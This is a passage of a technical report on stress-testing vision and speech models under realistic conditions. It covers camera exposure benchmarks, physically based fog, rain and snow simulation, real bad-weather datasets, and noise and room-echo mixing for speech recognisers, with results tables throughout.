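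| | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2,000 pictures on a screen | 1,000 of the same pictures, printed |
| Lighting | two lamps, on or off | six combinations of brightness and direction |
| Automatic exposure | 5 shots per picture and lighting | 5 shots per picture and lighting |
| Manual settings | 64 for one half of the pictures, 27 for the other | 27 |
| Photographs | 202,000 | 192,000 |

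The 27 settings are widely spaced, combining ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000 with shutter speeds of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second and apertures of f/5, f/9 and f/16 (a higher number is a smaller opening). *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports an ISO range of 200 to 12,800 in the half with 64 settings, but only 50 to 3,200 in its own collection of Flickr photographs. Some ImageNet-ES pictures have also lost the features needed to recognise the object. An average over all settings is therefore a stress test and doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary camera use.

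The first of the 2024 study's three main findings concerns *out-of-distribution detection*, methods that flag inputs unlike the training data. On ImageNet-ES, an old method that uses the model's confidence was better at flagging misclassified pictures than ViM, a recent method. ViM still accepted many pictures when the model's accuracy was close to zero. But ViM was better at flagging pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object, so a detector needs to be tested on both tasks.

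The second finding is that fine-tuning the image classifier ResNet-50 with heavy digital alterations raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but not on ImageNet-ES, where accuracy fell slightly from 49.6% to 49.1%. When photographs from ImageNet-ES replaced half of the training images instead, accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose to 55.8%. The training and test photographs came from the same camera and room, so some of that gain may not carry over to another camera. The lack of gain from the digital alterations is more useful to a tester, because it shows that a model can score better on ImageNet-C without becoming more robust to changes in exposure.

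Third, the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of model. ResNet-50 was right 32.2% of the time under automatic exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting. A small model with the best setting beat a model that had about 120 times as many parameters but used automatic exposure. The best setting was identified afterwards using the correct answers, so these figures are an upper limit. The 2025 study proposed a practical method called Lens, which takes several pictures and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. Across 12 model configurations, Lens raised average accuracy from 59.8% under automatic exposure to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

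Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) report newer results on both datasets in *Measurement Plasticity*. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, classified 87.6% of the original pictures correctly. Under automatic exposure, its accuracy fell to 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Methods that adapt a model after the picture is taken reached at most 58.2% and 41.7%, and adding digital changes of brightness and colour mostly made them worse. From the 27 pictures taken with manual settings, the researchers' own method selects the five most similar to ordinary ImageNet pictures in the model's early layers. Combining the predictions for these five by vote gave accuracies of 87.9% and 67.3%.

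### Is a photographed picture a fair test?

A screen is flat and emits light, unlike a visitor's face, which has depth, casts shadows and only reflects light. Baek and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2024 and suggested using prints or real objects. Prints don't emit light, but they are still flat, and every reproduction loses some detail.

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested how much the reproduction matters. They reprinted 20 of the pictures from ImageNet-ES Diverse in two sizes and photographed them with and without zoom, using the same manual exposure settings as the original dataset. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 model configurations.

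| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| the same 20 pictures in ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% |

Changing only the print size and zoom shifted accuracy under automatic exposure by 34 points, and Lens lost its advantage in all four set-ups. With only 20 pictures, differences of one or two points between columns mean little, but the differences between rows are far too large to ignore.

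Resolution explains only part of the gap. The cropped pictures in the small-print, wide-view set-up have nearly as few pixels as those in ImageNet-ES Diverse, yet accuracy on the cropped pictures was almost twice as high. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the white page around each print and left the print itself too dark. Poorer prints or differences in lighting or cameras could also have contributed, and the published data aren't enough to determine the cause.

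They also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, under three kinds of lighting. Automatic exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Picking the best of 288 settings with knowledge of the correct answer gave 97.9%, which suggests that exposure still matters a lot for real objects. That last figure is probably too high, though, because a model with 288 attempts at each object can get one right by luck. Twelve combinations of object and lighting are also too few for a firm comparison.

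The 34.2% for ImageNet-ES Diverse is therefore not an estimate of how accurately models classify photos from real cameras. Comparisons within one set-up are more reliable, because the print, camera and crop stay the same while the exposure changes. However, the ranking of Lens and automatic exposure reverses between set-ups, so the better method in one may not be better in another.

A real person standing in the porch is a better subject for the doorbell camera than a printed portrait. The camera's automatic exposure should stay on, because the tester also wants to measure how it responds when the sun is behind a visitor. If the tester saves the full picture and the exposure settings along with the crop that the model receives, they can check later whether the camera exposed for the sky and left the face too dark.

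## Fog, rain and snow

Fog hides a distant car more than a near one, whereas sensor noise affects near and distant objects alike. To imitate fog, a tester therefore needs the distance to everything in the scene, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into the camera's view. This added daylight, called *airlight*, makes distant objects look pale.

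Let $\beta$ be the share of light that fog removes per metre, the $\sigma$ of the earlier lidar formula. A constant fractional loss per metre means exponential decay, so the fraction of an object's light that survives a distance $\ell$, called the *transmission*, is

$$t = e^{-\beta \ell}$$

To find the airlight, divide the path into thin slices. A slice at distance $s$ from the camera adds $\beta L\,ds$, where $L$ is the colour of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. A fraction $e^{-\beta s}$ of this reaches the camera, and the slices add up to

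$$\int_0^{\ell} \beta L\, e^{-\beta s}\, ds = L\,(1 - e^{-\beta \ell}) = L\,(1 - t)$$

An object whose colour is $R$ in clear air therefore appears in the foggy picture as

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1 - t)$$

Suppose the fog has a brightness of 200, and a dark car (40) and a white van (180) are 50 metres away. With $\beta$ = 0.02 per metre, $t$ is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, and the two vehicles appear at 141 and 193. The airlight is the same for both, so it cancels out of the contrast between them, which shrinks from 140 to 52, or 37% of its original value. At 100 metres, $e^{-2}$, or 14%, would remain.

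Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this equation to add fog to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a label for every pixel. They define visibility as the distance at which transmission has fallen to 5%, which is $2.996/\beta$. Their dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has five densities:

| $\beta$ per metre | Visibility | Contrast left at 10 m | at 50 m | at 100 m |
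|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |

The lidar formula earlier in the report sets the limit of visibility at 2% instead of 5%. By that definition, the fog in the middle row has a visibility of 196 metres, so a test report should give $\beta$ as well as the visibility. The equation also assumes that the fog is uniform and that $L$ is the same across the picture. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because street lamps and headlights light night fog unevenly.

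Hendrycks and Dietterich generated the fog in ImageNet-C with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces a random cloud-like texture without accounting for distance. A pedestrian 10 metres away and a lorry 100 metres away therefore fade by similar amounts, whereas in real fog with 150 metres of visibility the pedestrian would keep 82% of the contrast and the lorry 14%. Ignoring distance matters a lot for street scenes but little for close-ups of a single object. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also notes that such benchmarks apply the same fixed settings to every image. A severity of 3 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular visibility.

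### Where the distances come from

Cityscapes comes with distances estimated from a pair of cameras, but the estimates have large holes and errors. To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues discarded distances where the two cameras' colours didn't match, divided each picture into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, and fitted a flat surface to the distances within each patch. Where a patch had too few reliable distances, they used the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission without blurring it across the edges of objects.

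*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) compared Foggy Cityscapes with fog in computer-rendered streets, where every distance is known exactly, and found that errors in Foggy Cityscapes' distances still leave visible faults in its fog. The paper also warns that datasets usually supply depth, measured straight ahead from the camera, while the fog equation needs the length of the light's path. For an object 45 degrees off to the side, the path is 1.4 times the depth.

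Fog added to a photograph of a sunny street leaves hard shadows and strong contrast, which real fog doesn't have. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the 550 of 3,475 photographs that showed overcast scenes and in which their method had taken the airlight colour from actual sky.

Kar, Yeo and colleagues made the approach usable on ordinary photographs with the toolkit in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022). It has 20 corruptions, most of which account for the shape of the scene, and it can use the same fog equation with distances that a neural network estimates from a single picture. In a test on three of the corruptions, a model's errors with estimated and true distances had a correlation of 0.79. A comparison with professional image software found a correlation of 0.80, but it covered blur from poor focus, not fog. Kar and colleagues set the severity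 levels to match the amount of visible change in ImageNet-C, so a tester who needs a given visibility should set $\beta$ directly.

### Rain and snow

Rain makes streaks in the air, a thin haze over distant objects, drops on the lens, and reflections on wet ground. ImageNet-C has no rain corruption. Its snow corruption adds falling flakes, and its frost corruption overlays a photograph of ice crystals on the image, like ice on a windscreen.

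Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues (2026), in *Rain Beyond Streaks*, build up a rainy street in four steps:

1. Mirror the scene onto the road and pavement, then blur the reflection, mostly vertically.
2. Add puddles with irregular outlines taken from a smooth random pattern, and put ripples on them.
3. Add fog with the fog equation, plus a thin mist near the ground.
4. Draw streaks in ten layers, one for each range of distances. Each layer starts as random dots that motion blur stretches into lines, and the nearest streaks are the longest and brightest.

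When they added the effects in stages, reflections caused the largest further loss of performance for two segmentation models (models that label every pixel), and puddles added a little more. A test with streaks alone would have missed much of this loss. Their method leaves out drops on the lens. Each drop acts as a small, badly focused lens, so it replaces part of the view with a blurred patch. Visitors at the doorbell stand within two metres, which leaves little room for streaks in between, so drops on the lens are likely to matter more there.

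Realistic snow effects need both falling flakes and snow on the ground. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, add both to road scenes. Before editing, they convert the images to pixel values proportional to light intensity, which the fog equation requires. They then work from back to front, adding snow or wetness to the ground, adjusting the lighting, and adding fog and then falling particles. With a fixed random seed, raising the severity adds flakes without moving the existing ones, so two levels differ only in the amount of snow.

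One study tested three vehicle detectors on 4,201 settings of fog, low light, rain, snowfall and ground snow, alone and combined. It scored them by F1, which falls with both missed vehicles and false alarms, and the required score was 0.65.

| Detector | F1, clear | F1, medium fog and full low light | Settings that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
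| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

The order of the detectors reverses at this one combination, although YOLO11s passed far more settings overall. A tester who tried only that combination would have picked the detector with the fewest passes. Li and colleagues do not establish whether their results hold in natural weather on a new route.

### ACDC, a set of real bad-weather photographs

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 photographs from drives in Switzerland: 1,006 at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. They drove every route again by day in clear weather and used satellite positioning to match each bad-weather photograph with a clear-weather one of the same place.

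Annotators first labelled only what they could recognise in the bad-weather picture. They then used its clear counterpart and the original video to fill in parts that fog or snow had hidden. Labelling took 3.3 hours per picture on average. The dataset marks the regions that needed this help, so a tester can separate a model's mistakes on legible parts from its guesses about parts that people couldn't identify from the bad-weather picture alone.

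Models trained on Cityscapes did badly. The table shows the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes such as road, person and car.

| Model trained on Cityscapes | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |

HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes itself, but weather does not explain all of the gap, because the country and the camera changed as well. The camera's position also varied, behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. After training on ACDC, HRNet reached 75.0%, so the images still contain most of the information needed for the task.

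Snow cover causes a problem that adding falling flakes to an image can't reproduce. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ model for each condition, the snow model had the lowest scores for road and pavement, probably because the two look alike under snow.

Each ACDC image shows a single, intense condition, so ACDC scores don't estimate performance in average weather. The ACG benchmark includes combinations such as rain at night. *BTSeg* (2023) reports that ACG has 922 images.

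### Does synthetic weather rank models correctly?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They used segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), in 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). They tested the models on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, all at severity 3, and on the real pictures in ACDC. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

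| Synthetic test | Real pictures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| average of all 15 corruptions | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| snow | snow | 0.867 |
| frost | fog | 0.680 |
| fog | fog | 0.349 |
| brightness | night | 0.270 |

Each model's worst score across the 15 corruptions correlated with its ACDC score slightly better than its average did. The overall result also held for two other measures, with correlations of 0.782 to 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.688 to 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels.

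Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, and even that researchers needn't photograph bad weather. The result for the average supports the first claim fairly well. The second claim goes too far for fog and night, and they acknowledge that the corruption types aren't equally reliable.

The weak result for night isn't surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, while real night pictures are dark, noisy and full of lamps. The synthetic fog ignores distance, which could explain the weak result for fog, but the study did not test depth-aware fog, so its results don't show whether the fog equation would do better. It might not, because *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that object detectors' scores on flat and depth-aware corruptions correlate strongly.

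Results on synthetic frost correlated more strongly with results on real fog than results on synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it measures. But the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.05 to 0.65 for synthetic fog and 0.40 to 0.85 for synthetic frost. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related; six, for example, are different sizes of SegFormer. The comparison of single conditions omits rain because ImageNet-C has no rain corruption.

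### Ranking models is not predicting a failure rate

Suppose three models score 70, 65 and 60% in synthetic fog and 50, 40 and 30% in real fog. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, but the synthetic test overstates the real-fog scores by 20 to 30 points. Adding a constant to all the scores from one test, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged, so correlation doesn't measure how close the synthetic scores are to the real ones.

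A tester can use a high correlation to shortlist models, as long as they resemble those in the study and their scores differ clearly. Even for snow, the synthetic score accounts for only about three quarters of the variation in real scores (0.867 squared), so two models a point apart may rank in the opposite order on real snow. A correlation across models also does not show that a change to one model will help, since training a model on synthetic fog may raise its synthetic score without making it better in real fog.

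There is better evidence that training on depth-aware fog can help. Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on 498 images from Foggy Cityscapes, and its score on 101 real foggy photographs rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. The gain doesn't show that a score in synthetic fog would match one in real fog, because they used the synthetic fog for training rather than testing.

To predict a failure rate, a tester has to compare actual scores in simulated and real conditions. Tijink and colleagues did this for rain. For SegFormer, scores in their simulated rain largely overlapped with scores in ACDC's real rain. For two other models, the simulated rain was harder than real rain, especially at high intensities. An older method with extreme streaks lowered scores far below those in real rain, while two others left them close to clear-weather scores, so the same model could look fragile or safe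 depending on the simulator. The comparison is flawed because the simulated rain falls on Cityscapes streets and the real rain on Swiss ones. A fairer test would add rain to ACDC's own clear pictures and compare the results with real rain in the same places.

### Weather from generative models

Image generators can now add weather on request, including wet roads and snow on roofs, without anyone writing a formula for the effect. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four such generators with two conventional software libraries, using each to add fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day pictures from ACDC. Three vision-language models judged whether each result looked real and kept the original scene intact. Pictures from the best generator passed about 3.6 times as often as those from the best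 library. Fog was the easiest condition, and night was still difficult.

The judges also rejected some real bad-weather photographs, and Ruck and colleagues did not check the verdicts against people's. The two can differ. In the study by Tijink and colleagues, 77 people ranked the new rain method as the most realistic of four, but Google's Gemini preferred an older one. Ruck and colleagues also did not measure whether an editor produces the amount of weather requested. A prompt for "heavy fog" does not specify a visibility in metres, so the severity of the weather in a generated picture is unknown until someone measures it.

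Label errors are a more serious problem. If an editor removes a parked car while adding snow, the original label still includes the car, and a detector is marked wrong for correctly not reporting it. Crowded streets are especially hard, and *HorizonWeaver* (2026) reports that existing editors struggle to preserve their content. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) found that blending the generated image with its source improved training data. Blending could also help keep objects in place in test images, though it may weaken the weather effect.

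Another solution is to label the generated pictures afresh. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) did this for 5,453 aerial pictures. Several models proposed boxes around vehicles, and people accepted or rejected each one. According to earlier work, such a decision takes about one second, compared with 26 seconds to draw a box. However, a vehicle that every model missed can still go unlabelled. The detectors were weak on the same types of scene in generated and real pictures, such as urban and industrial areas, but comparing scene types doesn't validate the generated weather.

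Rejecting faulty pictures can also bias a test. If an editor erases more cars when adding heavy snow than when adding light snow, removing those pictures leaves a milder test than the tester intended. The tester could detect this by comparing the rejection rates at each severity.

Weather sometimes changes the right answer. A car in the rain should still be labelled a car, but the correct braking distance is longer on a wet road. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) compared driving actions in its test, so it left out rain and snow.

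### Weather for lidar

KITTI-C, a test set for vehicles with both lidar and cameras, has 27 types of corruption at five severities. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) used three of them (rain, fog and strong sunlight) and averaged the scores over all five severities. An equally weighted average like this doesn't estimate performance at any actual site.

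When a system combines the two sensors, the test should simulate the same fog for both. If the tester sets severity separately for each sensor, one may get light fog and the other dense fog, a mismatch the vehicle would rarely meet on the road. With $\beta$ = 0.02 at the laser's wavelength, an echo from 50 metres keeps 14% of its clear-air strength because the light travels out and back through the fog, while an object at that distance keeps 37% of its contrast in the camera image. Droplets close to the laser sensor can also return echoes that appear as false objects.

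## Background noise and room echo in speech

Background noise is easier to simulate than fog because it adds to the speech. Simulating room echo requires a different operation because echo changes the speech itself.

### Mixing speech and noise

The tester starts with clean recordings of people speaking. Computer-generated voices are a poor substitute, because Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, found that they can substantially underestimate failure rates. The mixing then goes as follows:

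1. Choose a noise recording that the model has not met in training. Cut it to the length of the speech, or repeat it if it is too short.
2. Measure the level of the speech, using only the stretches where someone is speaking. The level is the square root of the average squared sample value.
3. Measure the level of the noise over the same stretches.
4. Multiply the noise by a gain that gives the target signal-to-noise ratio.
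5. Add the two recordings sample by sample.
6. Check that no value in the mix exceeds the limit of the file format.

For a speech level $L_s$ and a noise level $L_n$, the gain is

$$g = \frac{L_s}{L_n} \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

The exponent divides by 20 instead of 10 because levels are amplitudes, and power is amplitude squared. With a speech level of 0.10, a noise level of 0.05 and a target of 10 dB, the gain is 2 × 0.316, or 0.63. The scaled noise has a level of 0.032, so the power ratio is (0.10/0.032)², or about 10, which equals the 10 dB target.

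Pauses lower the speech level measured in step 2. If the person speaks for only half of the recording, the level averaged over the whole recording drops to 0.071, the gain comes out at 0.45, and the true ratio during speech is 13 dB instead of 10. A short command in a long recording would then get an easier test than a long sentence labelled with the same ratio. *FFASR* avoids this by finding the active speech with a standard method, ITU-T P.56.

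If the mix of speech and noise exceeds the format's limit, the tester should turn down the whole mix. For example, if the limit is 1 and the mix peaks at 1.25, multiplying it by 0.76 lowers the peak to 0.95 and leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Cutting off the peaks, known as clipping, would add a second disturbance. When Tay and colleagues flattened the highest 40% of amplitude values in read English, the average word error rate of seven recognisers rose from 4.1% to 15.6%. A noise test should include clipping only where the real microphone would overload too.

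### Why the kind of noise matters

*Oído* (2026), which presents a speech recogniser for a five-dollar chip, compares several noises at the same signal-to-noise ratios. The first four in the table are real recordings, and the babble is a mix of four other speakers. The figures are word error rates on 300 sentences.

| Noise | Whisper tiny.en, 10 dB | Whisper tiny.en, 5 dB | Best Oído model, 5 dB |
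|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| car | 5.8% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| kitchen | 6.6% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| living room | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| cafeteria | 8.3% | 12.3% | 7.2% |
| babble | 14.5% | 35.9% | 25.9% |

Babble at 10 dB harmed Whisper's performance more than any other noise did at 5 dB. All six systems tested were small, and larger ones would probably degrade less, but at 5 dB the noises ranked in the same order of harm for every system.

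The signal-to-noise ratio counts power at every frequency equally, but a recogniser relies on some frequencies more than others. Most of the energy in consonants lies between 2 and 8 kHz. Mains hum lies at 50 or 60 Hz and the lower multiples, so even a loud hum leaves the consonants fairly clear. Traffic is mostly a low rumble, with some tyre hiss higher up. Babble covers the same frequencies as the target voice, and it rises and falls like speech. A single competing talker pauses now and then, which leaves some of the target speaker's words clear, but the recogniser may also transcribe the competing talker's words.

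The microphone also changes the signal-to-noise ratio. *FFASR* uses a filter that cuts frequencies below 70 Hz to imitate a small device. This filter weakens a 50 Hz hum by 12 dB and hardly affects speech, so speech mixed with the hum at 0 dB would reach the recogniser at about 12 dB. Testers should apply such a filter before measuring the ratio.

Real-life recordings show a similar gap between kinds of background sound. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), the ten best of about 40 current recognisers had word error rates of 2.6% to 4.0% on speech with background music, but 12.5% to 19.5% on speech with noise such as crowds, traffic and restaurants. Nobody controlled the signal-to-noise ratio in these clips, so some of the difference may come from louder noise or harder speech. Even so, a single average for "background sound" would hide how much worse the recognisers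 did on speech with noise.

### What mixing leaves out

In noise, people speak louder and tend to use a higher pitch and stretch their vowels, which is called the *Lombard effect*. *FFASR* uses sentences read in a silent chamber and sets them all to one loudness, so its speakers never react to the noise. Mixing noise into such recordings can reproduce the ratio between a raised voice and the noise, but not the changed sound of the voice. It can also get the ratio wrong. If a street becomes 10 dB louder and a visitor at the doorbell speaks 4 dB louder in response, the ratio falls by 6 dB, but mixing the louder noise with an unchanged recording would lower it by 10 dB.

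Mixing noise into speech also bypasses the processing a device applies to sound before recognition. Automatic volume control and noise suppression react to speech and noise together, so the tester should run the mix through the device's own software.

An alternative is to sort real recordings by noise level. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) uses a model to estimate the noise in each recording, then reports the error rate for each range of noise. The recordings include any changes the speakers made in response to the noise. As with foggy photographs, however, the noisiest ones may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as speakers, topics or microphones. For the doorbell, a few dozen sentences spoken beside a real street would be enough to show whether the mixed test gives badly inaccurate results.

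### How a room changes speech

Clap once in an empty room and the sound arrives many times, first directly and then from the walls, floor and ceiling, until it dies away. A recording of this response to a single click is the *room impulse response*. Speech is a long series of clicks of different strengths, one per sample, and each sets off its own copy of the response. Adding up all the copies is called *convolution*:

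$$y(t) = \sum_{\tau} h(\tau)\, s(t - \tau)$$

Here $s$ is the dry speech, $h$ is the impulse response and $y$ is the speech as heard in the room. If $h$ is 1 at the start, 0.5 at 50 milliseconds and 0 at all other times, every sound repeats once at half its amplitude. A wall produces this delay when the reflected path is about 17 metres longer than the direct path.

The *reverberation time*, or RT60, is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power. In a room with a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, sound fades by about 10 dB every tenth of a second. If a consonant 15 dB weaker than a vowel starts a tenth of a second after the vowel ends, the vowel's echo is still 5 dB stronger than the consonant. With a reverberation time of 0.3 seconds, the echo would be 5 dB weaker than the consonant.

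That example assumes a distant microphone, where the echo is stronger than the direct sound. Each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by 6 dB, while the echo stays about equally strong throughout the room. Moving from half a metre to two metres therefore lowers the direct sound by 12 dB relative to the echo. A test report should state the distance as well as the reverberation time. The doorbell would need this test if it were in a tiled stairwell instead of an open porch, which has few walls to reflect sound.

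To combine echo and noise, *FFASR* follows the sound through the room:

1. Convolve the dry speech with the response from the talker's position to the microphone.
2. Convolve each noise with the response from its own position in the same room.
3. Add them, along with the microphone's own hiss.
4. Measure the signal-to-noise ratio at the microphone.

The noise recordings also have to be free of echo. A noise recorded in a restaurant already contains the restaurant's echo, and step 2 would add the echo of a second room. In step 4, *FFASR* counts both the speech and its echo as signal, so a recording with a high signal-to-noise ratio may still be hard to understand.

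A tester can measure impulse responses or compute them. The usual shortcut for computing them, the image-source method, treats walls as mirrors for sound and ignores scattering, the bending of sound around objects, and low-frequency room resonances. *FFASR* uses a more detailed simulator and compares it with measurements in one office, which was bare, furnished or fitted with sound-absorbing panels. The average word error rate of 15 leading recognisers was 29.0% with measured responses and 27.7% with simulated ones. This is good evidence that the two give similar average results in that office, though most of the researchers work for Treble, which sells room simulation software. The gap reached 12.7 points for some fragile recognisers, so a small average gap doesn't guarantee a small gap for a particular model.

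### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* has 114 scenarios and perturbs English audiobooks, English TED talks and Spanish audiobooks. The noise comes from four collections of real recordings. The main text lists signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, but a table in the appendix lists 0, 10, 20 and 30 dB, so anyone reusing the benchmark should check the files.

For rooms, it includes both measured and simulated impulse responses. The simulated ones have four severity levels, with average reverberation times from 0.27 to 1.33 seconds. It also has a separate effect that adds distinct echoes delayed by 0.125 to 1 second. The unaltered recordings it includes are of meetings (AMI) and dinner parties (CHiME-6), both recorded with a microphone on each speaker and another in the room.

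The table's first column gives the plain word error rate for five of the English models, and the other columns show how much their errors rise. The benchmark divides each rise by an estimate of the scenario's difficulty, so those scores can rank models within a column but aren't percentage points.

| Model | Clean speech | Real noise | White noise | Rooms | Meetings and dinners, room microphone |
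|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 40.9 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 41.8 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 2.7 | 15.3 | 45.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 |

NVIDIA's Canary was then first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking based on ordinary speech datasets, and Whisper large-v2 was tenth. On *Speech Robust Bench*, Whisper came first and Canary fifth when averaged over all non-adversarial perturbations. Canary's losses in real noise were close to Whisper's. The gap was larger for room acoustics, where distinct echoes and measured impulse responses hurt Canary most. The average also includes special effects such as pitch changes, which matter little for a doorbell or a meeting recorder.

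Parakeet did best in white noise (a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies), but both Whisper models beat it in real noise. The last column compares meetings and dinner parties with audiobooks, so its scores need more caution. People at a dinner interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, so only part of the loss in accuracy comes from the room.

### Current recognisers

These models are now old. Newer recognisers are better on clean speech, but rooms still cause large losses. *FFASR* gives these averages for its 15 leading systems:

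| Condition | Talker stays still | Talker moves |
|---|---|---|
| close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4% | – |
| in a room, 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| in a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 23.2% |
| in a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 43.5% |

The step from the first row to the second adds both echo and some noise, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. Goswami (2026), in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, isolates echo by comparing the same sentences with and without a real room response. Echo added 2.3 points to the word error rate of Whisper large-v3 and 15.5 points to that of the smallest Whisper model. Longer echoes caused more errors in *Oído*'s tests of a talker two metres away. The word error rate of the English-only version of the smallest model rose from 5.6% to 10.2% with a reverberation time of 0.4 seconds, and to 22.5% with 0.8 seconds.

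Tay and colleagues tested seven widely used systems on read and conversational speech. These are the averages for English:

| Change to the recording | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| reverberation time of 0.4 to 1.6 s | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| distance of 4 to 16 m | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The last row is striking because the noise covers none of the words. Each recording has three or five bursts of only 0.2 or 0.4 seconds. Long stretches without speech can make recognisers output words that nobody spoke, and a few systems that add many such words could account for much of the 87.6%. Testers should therefore keep the pauses in the recordings, add noise to them as to the rest of the audio, and count added words separately from missed ones.

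Combined disturbances can make speech recognisers omit or invent words, according to *Mega-ASR* (2026), which covers 54 plausible combinations of seven basic disturbances.

Results for white noise vary widely. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open recognisers on speeches from the European Parliament. White (Gaussian) noise at 10 dB had little effect on the overall word error rate, while strong reverberation raised it for some models, but they do not give the error rates. Their main reverberation setting used measured rooms with a median reverberation time of about half a second. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), white noise at 10 to 15 dB raised the word error rate from 8.0% to 31.0%. That speech already had room echo, which may have made the noise more harmful, but the two studies also differ in their models and recordings.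 A good result in white noise at 10 dB is therefore weak evidence of robustness to noise in general.

Lebryk and colleagues added the noise to study a different problem, which is that some recognisers reproduce mistakes in the official transcripts of these speeches even though the audio contradicts them. About 3% of the words in the transcripts appear to be wrong. Canary-Qwen reproduced 22% of these mistakes on the original recordings but only 3% with noise. This made its output more faithful to the audio, but would by itself raise its measured word error rate by about 0.6 points (19% of 3%), because the score is based on the transcripts. Cohere's recogniser still reproduced 29% of the mistakes in noise. Perturbing a public test set therefore doesn't remove the advantage of a model tuned to it, and new recordings are safer.

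### Speech language models

Speech language models take audio directly and can transcribe it or answer questions about it. In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of these models on speech overlaid with one to four real noises. The table shows results for Qwen3-Omni, one of the strongest.

| Noises added | Word error rate | Spoken maths problems solved | Score on questions about speech |
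|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 91% | 81 |
| 1 | 6% | 63% | 81 |
| 2 | 48% | 40% | 81 |
| 3 | 260% | 18% | 76 |
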